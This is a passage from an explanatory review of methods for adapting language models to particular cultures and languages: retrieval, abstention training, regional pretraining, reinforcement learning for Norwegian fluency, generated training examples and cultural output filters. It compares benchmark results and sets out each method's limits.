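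Retrieval also needs a written source. Guo and colleagues found that web pages explained proverbs much better than they explained manners, so a search may find little about how to address an elder in a particular town.

In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe ways around some of these problems. Fanar-Sadiq, the Islamic part of their system, sends each question to a suitable tool, such as a calculator for inheritance shares or a search of legal sources. The main model also learned to put markers around any verse it quotes, so software can check the wording against the Qur'an. Human raters could also catch a misquoted verse, but only in the answers they read.

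The team also taught the model to abstain. They found questions for which an earlier version had invented answers, replaced those answers with replies such as "I don't know", and trained the model on the result. On IslamicFaithQA without retrieval, Fanar-2-27B answered 26% of questions wrongly and declined another 26%, while ALLaM 7B answered 58% wrongly and declined only 4%. Fanar-2-27B is nearly four times as large as ALLaM 7B, so the difference can't be credited entirely to abstention training.

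### Models built for one region

Several countries have their own language models, usually adapted from American, French or Chinese ones. *Fluent but Foreign* compared six Indian models with six global ones. It tested them on etiquette, opinions and help with writing, as well as the factual questions described earlier.

The largest fall was on etiquette. Sarvam-M, an Indian model adapted from Mistral 3.1 24B, got 35% of the questions about India right, barely better than guessing, while the original Mistral model got 61%. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt using only her left hand. Mistral correctly called this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M accepted it. Only 29 questions were about India, but a fall of 26 points is hard to dismiss.

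On 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ, none of the Indian models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion when the researchers asked in plain English. For example, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern the country, while Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Many developers would be content with that answer, so a mismatch with public opinion isn't always a fault.

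The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that an American respondent is a closer guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models. That was true for the plain English questions, but with some other prompts, Sarvam-M came closer to Indian values than the average American did.

The writing test is closer to everyday use. The researchers asked 115 Indians to write short pieces on subjects such as their favorite food and festival, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian 92% of the time. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. Sarvam-M also suggested a barbecue to a participant who chose India's Independence Day.

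Telling Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, so the model evidently contained the relevant information. But its text still read like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

The researchers blame the training data. The developers of several of the Indian models had used software to translate English examples into Hindi. A model can learn Hindi from a translated answer about an American barbecue, but not what people in India do on a holiday.

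Arabic models have done better. Abbas and colleagues built Fanar-2-27B by continuing the pretraining of Google's Gemma 3 27B on more than 100 billion pieces of text, nearly half of them Arabic. The table compares Fanar-2-27B with the assistant Google made from the same starting model. Jais 2 and ALLaM are Arabic models trained from scratch.

| Test | Fanar-2-27B | Gemma 3 27B | Jais 2 70B | ALLaM 7B |
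|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge (PalmX) | 85.4% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 84.6% |
| Arab culture (PalmX) | 72.7% | 70.7% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Fanar team's own cultural test | 4.32 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 4.10 |
| Math (MATH500) | 81.0% | 88.6% | 70.2% | 21.0% |

Fanar leads by only two points on each PalmX test. It leads by much more on the team's own test, but the team ran that test after every training stage to guide its work. Fanar also lost nearly eight points in math.

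IslamicFaithQA offers stronger evidence from outside Fanar. ALLaM 7B answered 37.8% of the questions correctly before any extra training, about twice as many as either of two global models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B (19.4%) and Mistral 7B (19.0%).

These results may be consistent with the Indian ones, because the Arabic models' clearest successes were on facts about Islam, which many Arabic texts explain, while the Indian models failed mainly on manners, opinions and style. A model can do well on facts and less well on the rest. Jais 2 did best on both PalmX tests but slightly worse than Gemma on the Fanar team's cultural test.

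The amount and origin of the text probably matter too. Further pretraining on Japanese text helped Llama far more than feedback did, which fits Fanar's gains. But Fanar's gains are hard to separate from the effects of feedback, because its preference tuning included answers that users had disliked, paired with better ones, and its fine-tuning included Palm, the collection that native Arabic speakers wrote.

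### Natural language without native example answers

A model's answers can be factually correct and still read like a poor translation. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to avoid this in Norwegian, which lacks example answers written by native speakers.

They began with NorMistral 11B, which had learned fluent Norwegian from further pretraining, and showed it 1,000 English conversations so that it would learn to answer questions. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores. The model wrote eight Norwegian answers to each question. A judge, Mistral Nemo 12B, scored each one with the help of an English reference answer. Training made the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, according to this formula:

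Push = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four answers score 8 and four score 6, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1, so training pushes the model towards the first four answers and away from the others equally strongly. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

The model trains only on sentences it wrote itself, so it never copies a translation or the judge's clumsy Norwegian. But for the same reason, it can't learn a fact that none of its answers contains.

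For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model on machine-translated questions and answers. They also included Mistral Nemo as a third model. Five native speakers then compared pairs of answers to 100 questions and either picked the more fluent answer or called it a tie.

| Pair | First model won | Second model won |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and translated examples | 67.5% | 32.5% |
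| Reinforcement learning and Mistral Nemo | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| Translated examples and Mistral Nemo | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had an average win rate of 79.7% against its two opponents, and the model trained on translated examples had one of 60.0%. Each tie counts as half a win for both models. These averages understate the difference between the two models because both include easy wins over Mistral Nemo. When the two were compared directly, the reinforcement learning model won by about two to one. About a third of those comparisons were ties, so the translated examples had done limited damage.

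The judge's own fluency in Norwegian made little difference. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges and measured fluency automatically. The correlation between the judges' fluency and that of the models trained with them was only 0.07.

This experiment measured fluency, not cultural knowledge. The researchers define fluency as independent of factual accuracy, so an answer in perfect Norwegian could still win even if it wrongly put the country's Constitution Day in June. The method also relies on a model that already writes the language well, which requires plenty of native text for pretraining, and a language with few books or websites would lack that text.

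### Generated examples

Developers can also have language models write the training data. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) produced 1,500 English examples this way in *AlignCultura*. They took questions that Banerjee and colleagues had collected, sorted them into UNESCO's categories of culture, and had Llama 3.1 8B write more for categories with few questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and Llama kept those it rated helpful, harmless and honest. More than half of the examples fall into two categories for festivals and markets, while opera and musical instruments have one example each.

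Kashyap and colleagues report in their abstract that culturally fine-tuned models "reduce cultural failures by 18%". This is the difference between the failure rates of CulturePark, a culturally fine-tuned model (36.4% of questions), and Qwen3 8B (54.9%). The two models differ in more than their cultural training, and the paper doesn't compare the same model with and without the 1,500 examples, so its results can't show how much the examples help. Another limitation is that models did the scoring. On a combined measure of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, CulturePark scored 49.1, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly below Claude 3 Opus (50.3), neither of which had special cultural tuning.

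The paper's opening example is the question of whether families should serve alcohol at all their gatherings. The approved answer is that customs vary and that a respectful host considers everyone's preferences. A model could learn to give this sensible advice without learning anything about a particular culture.

### Filters

A filter checks an answer after the model has written it. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) introduces one for Arabic and English that scores each answer from 1 to 5 on both harmlessness and how well it fits widely held Arab norms. A chatbot's developer decides how low a score must be before the filter blocks the answer. The filter was trained on several hundred thousand questions and answers that a panel of language models had scored.

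Three people rated 1,448 answers to questions about sensitive norms to test the filter. The filter's cultural scores differed from the people's average by 0.79 points, while each person differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. Large models given only written instructions were off by 0.91. On another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the filter reached 0.54 and the people reached 0.64, so it was not quite as reliable as a person.

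The ratings also show how often models offend on such questions. About 20% of the answers from the first Fanar model and ALLaM scored below 3, compared with 30% to 37% of those from GPT-4o, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Most of the questions came from complaints by users of Fanar's chatbot, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

A filter can block a bad answer but cannot supply a better one. Fatehkia and colleagues designed their filter to catch violations of norms, not factual errors, so it could pass a respectful answer that misquotes the Qur'an. They also chose not to model differences among Arab communities. Their example is a chatbot that calls frog meat safe to eat and a delicacy, which they say conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. Most Sunni schools forbid frog meat, but the Maliki school, which predominates in North Africa,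 has traditionally allowed it. A filter built on the most widely shared norm could therefore block an answer that is correct for a Moroccan.

### Matching remedies to failures

The table includes two remedies from earlier sections, naming the place or school in the question and marking training data by culture.

| Remedy | Missing facts | Unused knowledge | Disputed questions | Poor fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
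| Retrieval | Helps if a written source exists | Can help by supplying a relevant passage | Helps only if the sources cover each tradition | Not designed for this |
| Training to abstain | Adds no facts, but can reduce invention | May hide correct answers | Avoids the question without explaining it | No effect expected |
| Further pretraining on local text | Helps, though it needs a lot of text | May help, but hard to separate from new facts | Does not settle them | Helps |
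| Fine-tuning on translated examples | Adds little about local life | Can make answers less local | Does not settle them | Can leave traces of translation |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | Cannot add a fact that none of the answers contains | Could help if the judge knows the right answer | Follows the judge's view | Preserves fluency from pretraining |
| Generated examples | Limited to what the generating model knows | Could help, but *AlignCultura* did not test this | Can teach general caution | Depends on the generating model |
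| Filter | Adds no facts | Blocks a bad answer without finding a better one | May enforce the majority's norm | Not designed for this |
| Naming the place or school | Adds no facts | Often helps, but can bring out stereotypes | Helps users who name their tradition | No effect expected |
| Marking training data by culture | Did not improve everyday knowledge | Helped one small model with social norms | Untested | Untested |
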